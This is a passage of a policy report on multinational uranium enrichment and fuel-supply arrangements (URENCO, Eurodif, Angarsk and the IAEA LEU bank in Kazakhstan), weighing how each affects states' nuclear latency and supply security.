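The forms of sharing differ most in what a government would still hold immediately after breaking with its partners. Within each form, a host can also be in a very different position from a shareholder or customer.

| Arrangement and the state's role | Machines | Material | Skilled staff | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel guarantee or fuel bank: customer | None | Fuel already delivered | None | None |
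| Black-box plant abroad: shareholder | None | Fuel already delivered | None with centrifuge skills | None |
| Black-box plant at home: host | The whole plant | All uranium on site | Local staff kept away from the technology | None, but the machines can be studied |
| Joint plant with shared technology: host | The whole plant | All uranium on site | Trained operators and engineers | Many or all |
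| International ownership: host | The plant on its soil | All uranium on site | Local staff and returning nationals | Open to all under the 1946 plan |
| International ownership: other states | None | Leased, denatured fuel | Returning nationals | Open to all under the 1946 plan |

A state that owns shares in a plant abroad would take the longest to get a weapon, because it would have to build an enrichment plant from nothing. Even experienced builders take years. In 2005 URENCO expected to bring its American plant into operation by late 2008, about two years after starting construction, but the plant opened in 2010. A state without designs or trained engineers would probably need longer, while a host that seized a working plant might need only months. This is why the IAEA expert group thought that Eurodif, where France kept the technology and the management, was more valuable than URENCO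 as a model for non-proliferation. The group also recognised that the Eurodif model might attract few members, because it suits states that want fuel and have little interest in running a plant or learning how it works.

URENCO's division of labour is meant to make a national takeover harder. Until a reorganisation in 1993, each of the three countries could design, make and operate centrifuges. By 2005 the company had concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands, and research and development in Germany. The expert group concluded that existing plants could keep running if a member left and put its plant under a new national organisation. The hardest tasks would be making centrifuges for new capacity and, for a member without the research arm, rebuilding its own. Germany would find the research easier than its partners would, because the unit that improves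 URENCO's centrifuges still works from the company's German subsidiary.

The division of labour therefore delays expansion much more than it delays misuse of the machines already installed. That could be an obstacle for a small plant, but it matters little for Gronau, because a bomb programme would need only a few per cent of the existing machines.

An arrangement adds years to a state's path to a weapon only when it replaces an enrichment plant that the state would otherwise have built or kept on its own territory. A fuel guarantee therefore adds no time for a state that already enriches uranium, unless it requires the state to close its plant. Converting a national plant into a joint one on the same site adds no time either. Any arrangement adds almost no time for countries that never intended to enrich, which include most countries with reactors.

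### The cost of seizing a joint plant

The formula gives the same answer for a national plant and a joint plant of equal size, so the case for joint plants must be that governments would be less willing to seize them. According to the IAEA expert group, a host seizing a plant would create a political emergency, expel the foreign staff, leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and run the plant alone. It would alienate its partners, risk retaliation and alert everyone else, the group hoped, within the three months needed to respond. The group also suggested that hosts could waive their right to leave the treaty, or promise to keep safeguards in place and return equipment if they left.

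Nephew and Clawson (2025) argue in *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* that negotiators should count every centrifuge in a plant inside Iran as one that Iran could later seize, whoever owns or runs it at first. In their view, foreign workers and monitors would not change this, and Iran might even take American inspectors hostage if it decided to build a weapon. Their approach agrees with the formula and is a sound measure of what Iran could do, but it overstates the risk, because a government that must expel foreign engineers before it can start has to reveal its intention earlier than one whose own staff run the plant. How much this earlier warning helps depends on whether other governments would act within the few months left.

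The political consequences of seizing a plant also differ widely between hosts. Germany has allies and export markets to lose, and domestic opposition to a weapon is strong. OSW cites a November 2025 survey in which 82% of Germans opposed their country having its own nuclear weapons. A government already under sanctions, with few partners to alienate, has much less to lose.

A joint venture can also break up without a seizure. The expert group warned that a member could leave and "go national" while staying in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. URENCO's founding treaty allows members to withdraw on a year's notice. The departing government would face difficult commercial negotiations, and IAEA inspectors would remain in the plant, but its partners' engineers would be gone. If it later decided to build a weapon, it would need to expel only the inspectors.

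## URENCO and Eurodif: the record of consortia that enriched uranium

URENCO and Eurodif both enriched uranium on an industrial scale. URENCO's members shared their centrifuge designs, while France kept Eurodif's technology to itself. URENCO has operated since 1971, and no member government has used its right to leave. Eurodif's plant ran from 1979 until 2012, and the company got into a dispute with Iran, one of its shareholders, at about the time the plant opened.

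### Why three governments pooled their centrifuges

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands each had a centrifuge programme before they formed URENCO, which WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, traces to decades of research in the three countries. In 1960 experts at the US Atomic Energy Commission judged West Germany's work the most extensive and complete in the world, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents. The work was then unclassified, and one American official worried that an unfriendly country such as China might someday buy centrifuges on the open market. In 1964 West Germany set up a state company at Jülich to make the machines reliable and cheap enough for industry, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* recounts.

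In their treaty, the governments gave mostly commercial reasons for the merger (UK government, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 1971). They expected nuclear power to grow quickly, wanted a European source of enriched uranium, and hoped a joint industry would help integrate their economies. They treated non-proliferation as a condition that any cooperation had to meet.

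Britain also had diplomatic motives. Harold Wilson's government wanted to join the Common Market, which France dominated. *Spinning into Europe* (2002), a history based on official documents, argues that Britain limited the partnership to the Dutch and the West Germans to weaken France's leading role and France's ties with West Germany. Britain also wanted a European supply of enriched uranium badly enough to risk serious friction with the United States.

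Some people already feared that the partnership would help West Germany develop a nuclear bomb. WISE notes that Dutch communists and a communist youth league paid much attention to West German "atomic armament" at the time. In February 1972, a British MP named Woof asked ministers to ensure that pooling knowledge did not make nuclear weapons in non-nuclear countries more likely (Hansard, 1972).

### What the members agreed at Almelo

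The governments signed the treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970, the day before the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. Article I gives each government, or the companies it nominates, an equal right to take part in the joint enterprises. For this reason, URENCO's shares are still divided into thirds.

Article II puts a Joint Committee over the company. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The committee decides on:

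- transfers of technology, and licences to use it, outside the three countries
- exports of equipment and enriched uranium
- the sites of major plants
- security rules and safeguards questions
- changes in the make-up of the joint companies

It can also issue directives that the companies must carry out. It has no part in daily operations, according to the *Governance* page on Urenco's website.

Article III bars members from commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership. A government that wants to start new commercial research must first offer it to the joint company, and may go ahead alone only if the company does not accept within four months. In return, the company must use its "best endeavours" to fill orders from customers in member countries, even if it needs new capacity. If the customer's country supplies any missing finance, the company must fill the order. This gives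 members a form of assured supply that is in one respect stronger than a fuel bank, because a government can secure more fuel by paying for more machines.

Article VI contains two promises about weapons. First, the governments must not let the technology, equipment or material help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. This expressly includes members of the partnership, so West Germany and the Netherlands accepted a ban on using the joint technology to build their own bombs five years before they ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Second, the joint enterprises must not produce weapons-grade uranium "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons", which does not rule out other military uses, such as submarine fuel.

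Article XV let members withdraw on one year's notice once the treaty had been in force for ten years. The articles on secrecy, weapons and safeguards would still bind a departing government, because Article XVII keeps them in force until the members agree on a replacement. The treaty has no procedure for taking centrifuges back from a member that leaves, so the partners would depend on that member's good faith or on outside pressure.

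### Khan's theft

URENCO's worst failure was a theft by a subcontractor's employee. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch engineering firm that worked for the project, copied centrifuge designs and took them back to Pakistan. His work had included translating German centrifuge documents into Dutch. Because the partners pooled their technology, both Dutch and German designs could be reached from one poorly guarded workplace.

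Within a few years Pakistan had bought dual-use equipment from several suppliers and used it to set up a secret enrichment programme, according to the National Security Archive. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold the technology to other governments. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) traces secret programmes in Libya and Iran to the theft, and adds that Iraqi agents also stole URENCO technology. Burr, in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology*, also lists North Korea. A secrecy understanding in effect since 1960 did not prevent any of this.

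It is hard to tell how much time the theft saved Pakistan. Scott Kemp, whose account the National Security Archive cites, describes an American team of no more than 15 people that mastered the centrifuge within 15 months, made every component in-house and ran a working cascade. A determined country could therefore develop the machine without stealing it. But Pakistan's industry was far weaker than America's, and tested designs and supplier names probably saved it years.

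The theft also does not prove that a joint company leaks more than a national one. A purely Dutch programme could have employed Khan, although it would have had fewer German documents for him to translate. The members tightened their rules afterwards. Hibbs and Rengifo report that since at least the mid-1990s the members have shared a system for protecting data, with support from counter-intelligence and law enforcement agencies.

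### The Brazilian contract

Brazil was an early test of the unanimity rule. It had long been interested in centrifuges. According to Burr, an American diplomat reported in 1954 that Brazil had secretly sent chemists to West Germany to study them. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, up to eight reactors along with other fuel technology. Brazil wanted centrifuges as part of the deal, but West Germany could not transfer them without its partners' consent and instead offered the jet nozzle, a less proven enrichment method.

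URENCO was still supposed to enrich fuel for the reactors, and exports of enriched uranium also needed a unanimous vote. The Dutch parliament objected, mainly because it wanted stricter control over the plutonium the reactors would produce. West Germany and Britain wanted to keep the contract. The Dutch held out until 1978 and then let the contract go ahead.

The veto therefore worked better for technology than for fuel. It kept URENCO's centrifuges out of Brazil, at least through official channels. For fuel, it gave the Dutch a delay and some bargaining power. Brazil later developed its own centrifuges and now runs the small plant at Resende.

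### Letting the technology into the United States and France

Each time URENCO's technology moved to a new country, the governments negotiated another treaty.

| Treaty and year of signing | Parties | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Almelo, 1970 | Britain, West Germany, Netherlands | Joint centrifuge development, manufacture and enrichment |
| Washington, 1992 | The three members and the United States | URENCO's plant in New Mexico |
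| Cardiff, 2005 | The three members and France | A joint centrifuge manufacturer, and French use of its machines |
| Paris, 2011 | The four governments above and the United States | A second American plant, under French ownership |

The Cardiff treaty made the largest change. URENCO moved its centrifuge knowledge into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and the French nuclear company Areva, now Orano, bought half of ETC. ETC designs and makes centrifuges for both owners, which still compete to sell enrichment. The treaty, published by the UK government as *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), sets up a committee of the four governments that must also decide unanimously. The governments must ensure that ETC's shareholders do not gain access to classified information through their shares. If secret information goes missing,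 the responsible national agency must promptly tell the other three.

France accepted tighter terms than Britain had. Any French plant that uses ETC machines must stay under IAEA safeguards, and its operator may not make weapons-grade uranium for weapons. These terms took account of France's nuclear arsenal, which the Treaty of Almelo did not need to cover.

Plants that use ETC centrifuges are in principle black boxes, even to the companies that run them, but Hibbs and Rengifo describe some "gray" areas in practice. ETC has given limited classified information to people who assemble the machines and to regulators, who must know that a plant is safe. In the United States, a small number of people at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and at URENCO's American subsidiary received it. Any country that licenses a plant on its territory will need to know something about what is inside.

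The black box also does little to limit what Germany knows, because ETC carries out its research and development at Jülich.

### A company for sale, with a full order book

In 2013 all three of URENCO's shareholder groups were prepared to sell. The British government wanted to reduce the national debt. The German utilities RWE and E.ON had wanted to leave for over a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to phase out nuclear power made them more determined. The Dutch had preferred to keep their third, but in May 2013 they agreed to sell it on condition that the three governments could approve shareholders, strip them of voting rights, dismiss directors and veto later sales. Other shareholders and possible buyers replied that nobody would want shares on those terms.

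Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to spread the technology, because governments guarded the secrets and shareholders never saw them. They were probably right, but the Dutch conditions showed that two aims of a commercial consortium conflict, because the powers that reassure governments also make the shares less attractive to investors. The planned sale did not happen, and the same owners still hold the three one-third stakes.

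Urenco has done well commercially. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025* puts its capacity at 17.2 million SWU a year, slightly below SIPRI's figure, and its order book at €21.3 billion, about ten times its 2025 revenue. Urenco had more than 50 customers in over 20 countries and made every delivery that year.

URENCO is adding 2.5 million SWU of capacity. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates that two new production lines should take the Almelo plant from 5.1 million to about 6.6 million SWU by 2030. The New Mexico plant is gaining 0.7 million by 2027. URENCO also plans to start construction in 2028 on a British plant that could make up to 27 tonnes a year of fuel enriched to just under 20%, according to its *Full year 2025 audited financial results* (2026). The German government knows of no plan for such a plant in Germany or the Netherlands.

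### Britain's military request

On 29 June 2026 URENCO announced that the British government had asked it to help restore the supply of reactor fuel "for defence purposes". British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. Britain stopped making this uranium in 1962 and has since relied on the United States, which ended all production of highly enriched uranium in 1992 and is now exploring a new plant for its own needs.

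The treaties do not forbid this, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), because Article VI covers uranium for bombs and Article III covers only commercial enrichment. Britain could therefore build a separate military plant with ETC centrifuges. The panel thinks this would be more practical than using URENCO's plant at Capenhurst, because the partners would be unlikely to approve military production there.

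*Deutscher Urananreicherer* (Wyputta, 2026), an August article in the German newspaper taz, asked whether Berlin could veto the work. Neither treaty committee has an explicit power to refuse centrifuges to a member, but the Dutch, German or French side could still block a sale through ETC's corporate structure by instructing its representatives to vote against it. The panel points out that this would be an internal company matter and the public might learn little about it.

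The Dutch government showed no wish to use that power. The foreign minister wrote to parliament on the day of the announcement (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2026). In the panel's translation, the minister wrote that Britain had kept the option of using the technology for national defence from the beginning, and that URENCO was "obliged to cooperate". The cabinet thought the British plan contributed to collective security. The panel judged that France was also extremely unlikely to object, since its own ETC-equipped plant supplies low-enriched uranium for naval reactors. Germany had made no public statement when the panel wrote in July.

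The request shows that the partners' veto, though strong when a member wants to send technology abroad, is much weaker when a member with nuclear weapons wants the technology for its own military.

### Eurodif and Iran's money

France organised Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden. It offered them shares in a plant at Tricastin, in southern France, that would use gaseous diffusion, a method France already knew from its weapons programme. The partners would share the costs and the output.

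Sweden soon withdrew, and in 1975 Iran took over its 10% stake. Iran held the stake indirectly, through its 40% share of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent about $1 billion towards building the plant and gained the right to buy a tenth of its output. At the plant's full capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, a tenth would have fuelled eight large reactors.

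After the 1979 revolution, the new Iranian government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme, stopped paying Eurodif and asked for its loan back. Eurodif demanded compensation for the broken contract, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. France repaid part of the loan in 1986 and 1987, and the two governments settled the rest in December 1991. Iran recovered about $1.6 billion in all, including interest. It kept its shares but had no right to enriched uranium, and it never received any from the plant.

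Iranian officials have often cited Eurodif as proof that their country cannot rely on foreign fuel, but the case is weaker than they suggest. Iran broke the contract first, and it had no working power reactor until 2011, so it lost no electricity for lack of the fuel. But it waited twelve years for its money, and its shares did not let it obtain fuel while the two governments were in conflict. An Iranian official could reasonably conclude that a stake in a foreign plant secures fuel only while relations with the host country are good. Iran's negotiators brought that view to later talks on joint enrichment.

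Eurodif succeeded in withholding technology. Iran learned nothing from its shareholding that would help it enrich uranium. Iran bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987, and these came from work Khan had copied in the Netherlands. France later gave up diffusion as well, and Orano now enriches uranium at Tricastin with ETC centrifuges.

### Gronau in the German debate

Doubts about American protection have led some Germans to discuss a bomb of their own, and URENCO's plant at Gronau comes up in the debate. *The road to the bomb (II)*, an article on a news site critical of German foreign policy, reports that a speaker named Pieper called for a German weapon more openly than almost anyone in the armed forces had dared. The military analyst Christian Mölling called the task "relatively unproblematic" technically. An expert from the Jülich research centre said Germany would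 need only a sufficient number of centrifuges, a number Gronau already exceeds.

Other politicians prefer a European project. Thomas Röwekamp, who chairs the defence committee of the German Bundestag, called German participation in a European nuclear weapons programme conceivable. He said Germany has no warheads but could bring a technological advantage to a joint effort, according to osna.fm's *CDU Signals Germany's Willingness to Join a European Nuclear Weapon Initiative*.

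Opponents of a German bomb disagree about how much protection the present rules give. ICAN Deutschland's *Atomares Deutschland 2025* (2026), a report by the German branch of the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, argues that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to any level and that only a political decision, which another government could reverse, keeps Gronau at reactor grade.

The German government described the controls in a March 2026 reply to the Left party, published in the Bundestag's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026). Gronau may not ship uranium enriched above 5%, and inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency, check how the company uses its material. The licence allows up to 4.5 million SWU a year, about a third more than the plant's current capacity. The government refused to disclose the number or type of centrifuges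 Gronau had replaced, citing commercial secrecy and non-proliferation.

ICAN is right about the machines. But a German government that used them to make nuclear weapons would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VI of the Treaty of Almelo, its matching promise at Cardiff and the renunciation of nuclear weapons in the 1990 treaty on German reunification, although none of these promises would physically stop it.

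Public opinion is a further obstacle, although polls differ on how many Germans are opposed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports a 2025 YouGov survey in which 49% of Germans opposed a national nuclear weapons programme and 34% supported one. In another poll, 44% of people aged 18 to 24 supported a German weapon. In the survey that OSW cites, 82% were opposed, and differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

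In November 2026 newspapers reported that the German state planned to buy the third of URENCO that RWE and E.ON hold. *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) put the price at about €4 billion, which would value the whole company at about €12 billion. Government sources said the aim was European control over a strategic fuel producer with a central role in Britain's deterrent, according to the German business paper Handelsblatt, cited in *Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund, 2026). The Christian Democrat Roderich Kiesewetter welcomed the plan (*Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes*, 2026).

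Critics linked the purchase to rearmament. The campaigner Matthias Eickhoff, quoted in *Atomare Rüstung* (Wyputta, 2026), accused Berlin of wanting to join the nuclear arms race through URENCO. Mona Neubaur, the Green minister whose state government supervises Gronau, was stunned by the price and objected to supporting a shift from energy to military uses.

The purchase would barely change Germany's nuclear latency, because the centrifuges and engineers are already in the country and the federal government has its vote on the Joint Committee. Ownership would, however, make it harder for the government to stay silent about military work. In 2020, members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, asked what formal power the German state had over the two utilities apart from legislation. If the state held the shares, it would have to account for its votes as a shareholder.

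### What the consortia did to latency

URENCO's effect on latency depends on what its members would have done without it. West Germany and the Netherlands would probably have built national plants, because both had working research programmes and expected a large market. The partnership was somewhat better than that because it gave each government a say over exports and new sites, put foreign colleagues in a position to notice misuse, and eventually spread design, manufacture and research across three countries.

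URENCO spread enrichment capability to Germany and the Netherlands, compared with having no enrichment in either country. Both now have large working plants and the engineers to run them, and the Dutch plant is one and a half times the size of the German one at Gronau. Neither government has tried to misuse its plant in more than fifty years, but both are NATO members under American protection, so their restraint is weak evidence of how a more isolated host would behave.

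URENCO is also poor evidence that a consortium can persuade countries to stay out of enrichment, because its members already had the technology. They merged existing programmes and gave up the right to run them commercially on their own. A country that has no centrifuges, or that other governments suspect of wanting a bomb, faces a different choice.

Eurodif comes closer to those cases. Belgium, Italy and Spain bought into a plant they could not copy, and none of them has an enrichment plant today. They might never have built one anyway, since they could buy fuel easily and had little reason to fear a cut-off. Iran did have reason to fear one after 1979, and it is the only Eurodif shareholder that started without its own enrichment technology and later built enrichment plants.

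## The Angarsk centre and the IAEA fuel bank: who joined and who drew on them

Russia revived the Eurodif arrangement in 2007 by setting up a company at Angarsk in Siberia that sells foreign governments a claim on enrichment but keeps the centrifuge technology secret. Three governments joined. Russia later placed a reserve of low-enriched uranium at the same site for countries that lose their usual supply, and in 2019 the IAEA opened its own fuel bank in Kazakhstan. No country is publicly known to have drawn on either reserve.

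### What a share in Angarsk buys

In January 2006, President Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international centres for enrichment, spent fuel, training and reactor research, with the International Uranium Enrichment Centre as the pilot. Russia had already offered Iran a joint enrichment venture on Russian soil but had made no progress. Anton Khlopkov's study in Yudin (2011), *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a volume from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a detailed account of what followed. Khlopkov directs a Moscow research centre and sits on an advisory board under Russia's Security Council, so the study is well informed but sympathetic to the project.

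On 10 May 2007, Russia and Kazakhstan signed an agreement founding the Angarsk centre as a joint-stock company under Russian law. A country that wants to join needs the existing members' consent and a treaty with their governments, and then names a company to hold its shares. Russia plans to keep at least 50% plus one share, so the other members could not outvote it.

The centre owns no centrifuges. It buys enrichment from the Angarsk Electrolysis Chemical Complex, a Russian plant that could deliver about 2.6 million SWU a year in 2011 and had set aside 600,000 SWU of that for the centre. The centre's share is less than 1% of today's world capacity. Article 9 of the agreement forbids Russia to transfer enrichment technology or equipment to the centre, to its members or to their citizens and companies. Foreign shareholders therefore own part of a trading company with a claim on the plant's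 capacity, but no part of the plant itself. Khlopkov considers the centre's lack of its own capacity the project's most serious shortcoming, because it makes membership less attractive. Russia has discussed letting the centre buy up to a quarter of the plant.

A 10% stake entitles its owner to 60,000 SWU a year, roughly half of what a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs. The owner pays market prices for the enrichment and gets dividends and a shareholder's vote. Ukraine paid only 2.6 million roubles, or about $100,000, for its 10% stake, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). A government could join at that price without being seriously committed to the idea.

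Russia has advertised the centre as working under IAEA safeguards, but inspectors cover only the building where the centre stores uranium. Russia put the whole enrichment plant on the list of sites the IAEA may choose to inspect, and Russia and the agency then agreed that inspecting it was not worthwhile. According to Yudin's volume, this was because the agency had already learned to inspect Russian-designed centrifuges at a plant in China and prefers to spend its budget on countries without nuclear weapons. The lack of inspections at the plant hardly matters for latency, since Russia has had the bomb since 1949. Inspecting the store was still a small gain in openness, because IAEA inspectors were not working anywhere else in Russia at the time.

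### The condition Russia dropped

Russia first intended to admit only countries without enrichment plants, and a draft of the founding agreement included this condition. During talks at the IAEA, several governments made clear that they would not give up the right to enrich. They included Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa, as well as Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which both later joined the centre. The negotiators removed the condition shortly before the signing.

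Under the final text, the centre's main task is to serve members "primarily" from states that do not develop enrichment at home. The text sets no penalty for a member that builds an enrichment plant. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007), circulated a month later, similarly describes the centre as oriented "chiefly" to such states.

Some accounts still say that members must give up enrichment. Loukianova, in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, reports that the company's charter requires this. The charter is separate from the treaty and could in principle be stricter, but Khlopkov states plainly that members remain free to pursue national programmes within the limits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Loukianova's claim probably reflects how Russian officials were still presenting the project in 2008.

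### Who joined

| Member | Date of agreement | Stake | Power reactors when it joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | May 2007 (founder) | 90%, falling to 70% as others joined | Supplied by Russia's own plants |
| Kazakhstan | May 2007 (founder) | 10% | None |
| Armenia | August 2009 | 10%, with the transfer due by mid-2011 | 1 |
| Ukraine | November 2009 | 10%, transferred in October 2010 | 15 |

Only Armenia's entitlement came close to matching its needs, since its one small reactor uses somewhat less than 60,000 SWU a year. The same amount would cover only 3 or 4% of Ukraine's requirement, and Kazakhstan had no reactor to fuel.

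The members also had other reasons to join. *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*, a blog post by Loukianova (2008), reports that alongside membership Russia offered Armenia a joint venture to mine and process uranium and help with the safety of its existing reactor, and said it was ready to build a new one. Kazakhstan, a major uranium producer, set up joint ventures with Russia for both mining and enrichment. It is therefore hard to say how much either government valued the guaranteed enrichment by itself. All three foreign members had also belonged to the Soviet nuclear complex and already depended on Russia for nuclear services.

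Russia failed to recruit beyond this group. Uzbekistan declined in October 2007, and a government source told Interfax that the country had its own view of the matter. Russia also approached Japan, South Korea, China, South Africa, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland and Slovakia, among others. Jordan, Mongolia and Vietnam were holding membership talks in 2011. But in June 2015, Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015) still listed only Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia as Russia's partners. Russia had been willing to sell almost half the company but found buyers for only 30%.

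The centre also did little business in its early years. It completed a pilot delivery in December 2008, mainly to test its arrangements for customs, shipping and insurance, and never named the customer. The contract for that delivery was still its only one in February 2011. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* reports that Ukraine later signed a contract.

### Angarsk since the invasion of Ukraine

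In 2022 Russia, the centre's majority owner, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which held 10% of the Angarsk company. Ukraine stopped taking Russian nuclear fuel, and Westinghouse's Swedish subsidiary became its only supplier of finished fuel, using uranium enriched by URENCO. The Ukrainian operator Energoatom then signed a long-term contract directly with URENCO, to follow supply contracts that ran until 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Urenco signs long-term fuel deal with Energoatom* (2023). It is unclear whether Ukraine has formally given up its stake in the Angarsk company, but the stake can have little practical value to it during the war.

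In 2007 Russia promised that a member in good standing would get its enrichment services "whatever changes take place in the international situation". Ukraine stopped buying, so the war did not test that promise. But the war does show, as Eurodif did, that a share in a foreign plant is worth little once relations with the host break down.

Kazakhstan was still taking an active part in the international centre in January 2020. That month, the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020) reported that the state uranium company Kazatomprom had sold all but one of its shares in a separate enrichment company with a very similar name. Readers can easily mistake that sale for an exit from the centre.

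Little public information exists about the centre's work since 2022. The founding agreement renews automatically every ten years, and its current term ends in August 2027. Unless Russia or Kazakhstan gave notice by August 2026, the agreement will continue until 2037.

### The Russian reserve

In June 2007, Russia proposed a separate reserve of LEU at Angarsk for any eligible IAEA member, not only the centre's shareholders. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved it in November 2009, despite some opposition, and Russia finished filling the reserve a year later. The agreement on the reserve took effect on 29 January 2011.

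It sets the size at 120 tonnes "in the form of uranium hexafluoride", enriched to between 2% and 4.95%, with at least a third at the top of that range. If this is the weight of the compound, the reserve contains about 81 tonnes of uranium and is slightly smaller than the bank in Kazakhstan. It may hold more uranium than that, since Rosatom describes it as two full loads for a 1,000-megawatt reactor. Estimates of the reserve's value in 2010 and early 2011 ranged from $250 million to $300 million. Russia supplied the uranium and pays for storage, inspection and transport to the port of St Petersburg.

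A country can apply to the IAEA's Director General for fuel if its supply has failed for reasons that are neither technical nor commercial. The agency accepts the claim if the evidence appears to support it and no clear information contradicts it. The country must have a clean inspection record and, if it has no nuclear weapons, must have placed all its peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. It then signs an agreement not to use the fuel for weapons or any other military purpose, and not to enrich it further, re-export it or reprocess it after use without the IAEA's consent.

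Once the country has signed, the Director General can order the LEU without asking Russia or the Board, which may include the governments responsible for the cut-off. Russia has already committed to issuing the transport and export licences promptly. At St Petersburg, ownership passes to the IAEA and then immediately to the buyer, because the agency did not want to be liable for an accident on the way. The buyer pays the average spot price for the month before the request, and Russia and the IAEA then discuss how to refill the store.

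Russia owns the uranium in the reserve until it reaches the port, so a country in dispute with Moscow would have to trust Moscow to honour its contract with the IAEA. The reserve therefore offers the least protection against a cutoff by Russia, the largest supplier.

### Paying for and filling the bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's bank avoids part of this problem because the agency owns the uranium. The idea of an international store of nuclear material goes back at least to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations (Arms Control Association, 2015). It became a practical project in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, promised $50 million. According to the Congressional Research Service, the offer required other donors to add $100 million within two years and the IAEA to take charge of the work.

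The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed the rest, bringing the total to $150 million. In 2015 the IAEA expected this to cover setting up the bank and running it for ten years. Jawerth later wrote that the money should last until 2036.

The Board authorised the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered a site the following July. Negotiating the terms took four more years. Kazakhstan's government approved the host-state agreement in April 2015, and the IAEA approved it in June (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Kazakhstan and IAEA sign agreement to set up LEU fuel bank*). The rest of the legal framework consists of a technical agreement with the energy ministry and a contract with the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, which stores the cylinders. The plant is in the eastern city of Oskemen, also called Ust-Kamenogorsk, and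 has handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. Kazakhstan's regulations govern safety and security at the site, alongside IAEA standards and safeguards.

The agency opened an 880-square-metre warehouse there in August 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*. It bought the LEU by open tender in 2018 from Orano and Kazatomprom. Orano's shipment arrived on 17 October 2019, after more than four weeks of travel by lorry to a French port, ship to Russia and train to Kazakhstan. Kazatomprom delivered the rest in December, and the bank began operating on 10 December.

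The IAEA bank took nine years to set up after the Board's decision, whereas Russia filled its reserve three and a half years after proposing it. Russia already had the uranium, the site and a government willing to pay. The IAEA had to find all three, and also needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

The IAEA owns the bank but relied heavily on Russia to set it up. Orano's cylinders crossed Russia by rail, and a Russian plant enriched the uranium that Kazatomprom supplied, which is nearly half the stock. Any uranium released from the bank would probably have to leave through Russia or China. Russia agreed in June 2015 to allow transit in both directions, and China offers another route if Russia refuses.

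### How the bank would release fuel

The IAEA has published the rules for a withdrawal. It would go through these steps:

1. The state shows that exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to one of its nuclear power plants. It must also be unable to obtain LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means.
2. The IAEA checks the state's inspection record. The agency's latest annual safeguards report must have concluded that no declared material went missing, and the Board must have no open safeguards question about the state. The state also needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement that will cover the LEU it receives.
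3. The Director General decides whether the request passes these tests and keeps the Board informed.
4. The state signs a supply agreement and pays the IAEA the full cost of restocking the bank.
5. The Ulba plant prepares the cylinders, which leave by train for a factory that can turn the contents into fuel.
6. The IAEA buys replacement LEU with the money it has received.

The payment rule should keep the bank full without further donations. It also means the user pays what LEU costs at the time of the crisis, which could be much more than the IAEA paid in 2018.

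At this point the state still has no fuel it can load into a reactor. A fabrication plant must convert the hexafluoride into uranium dioxide powder, press the powder into pellets and bake them at high temperature. Workers then grind the pellets to size, load them into metal tubes about four metres long and bundle the tubes into assemblies. The Congressional Research Service counted about a dozen companies offering this service for the most common type of reactor. Their total capacity in 2011 was almost twice the demand, but one maker's assemblies cannot simply replace another's, because each assembly has to match a particular reactor design and meet the licensing rules of the country concerned.

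Neither reserve helps a country that can't get its uranium made into fuel assemblies. When Ukraine broke with Russia, it needed both enriched uranium and a second source of fuel assemblies for its Soviet-designed reactors. Uranium hexafluoride from the bank in Kazakhstan would have been useless without a factory able to make those assemblies.

The bank is also small, with enough uranium for three reloads of a large reactor. That would give a country with one such reactor about three years to find a new supplier, but a country with 15 could refuel only three of them before the stock ran out.

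The main differences from the Russian reserve concern ownership and cost:

| | Reserve at Angarsk | IAEA bank in Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| In operation since | Early 2011 | December 2019 |
| Owner before release | Russia | IAEA |
| Who pays for upkeep | Russia | Donors |
| Who decides on a release | IAEA Director General | IAEA Director General |
| Price to the user | Average spot price | Full cost of restocking |
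| Must the user renounce enrichment? | No | No |

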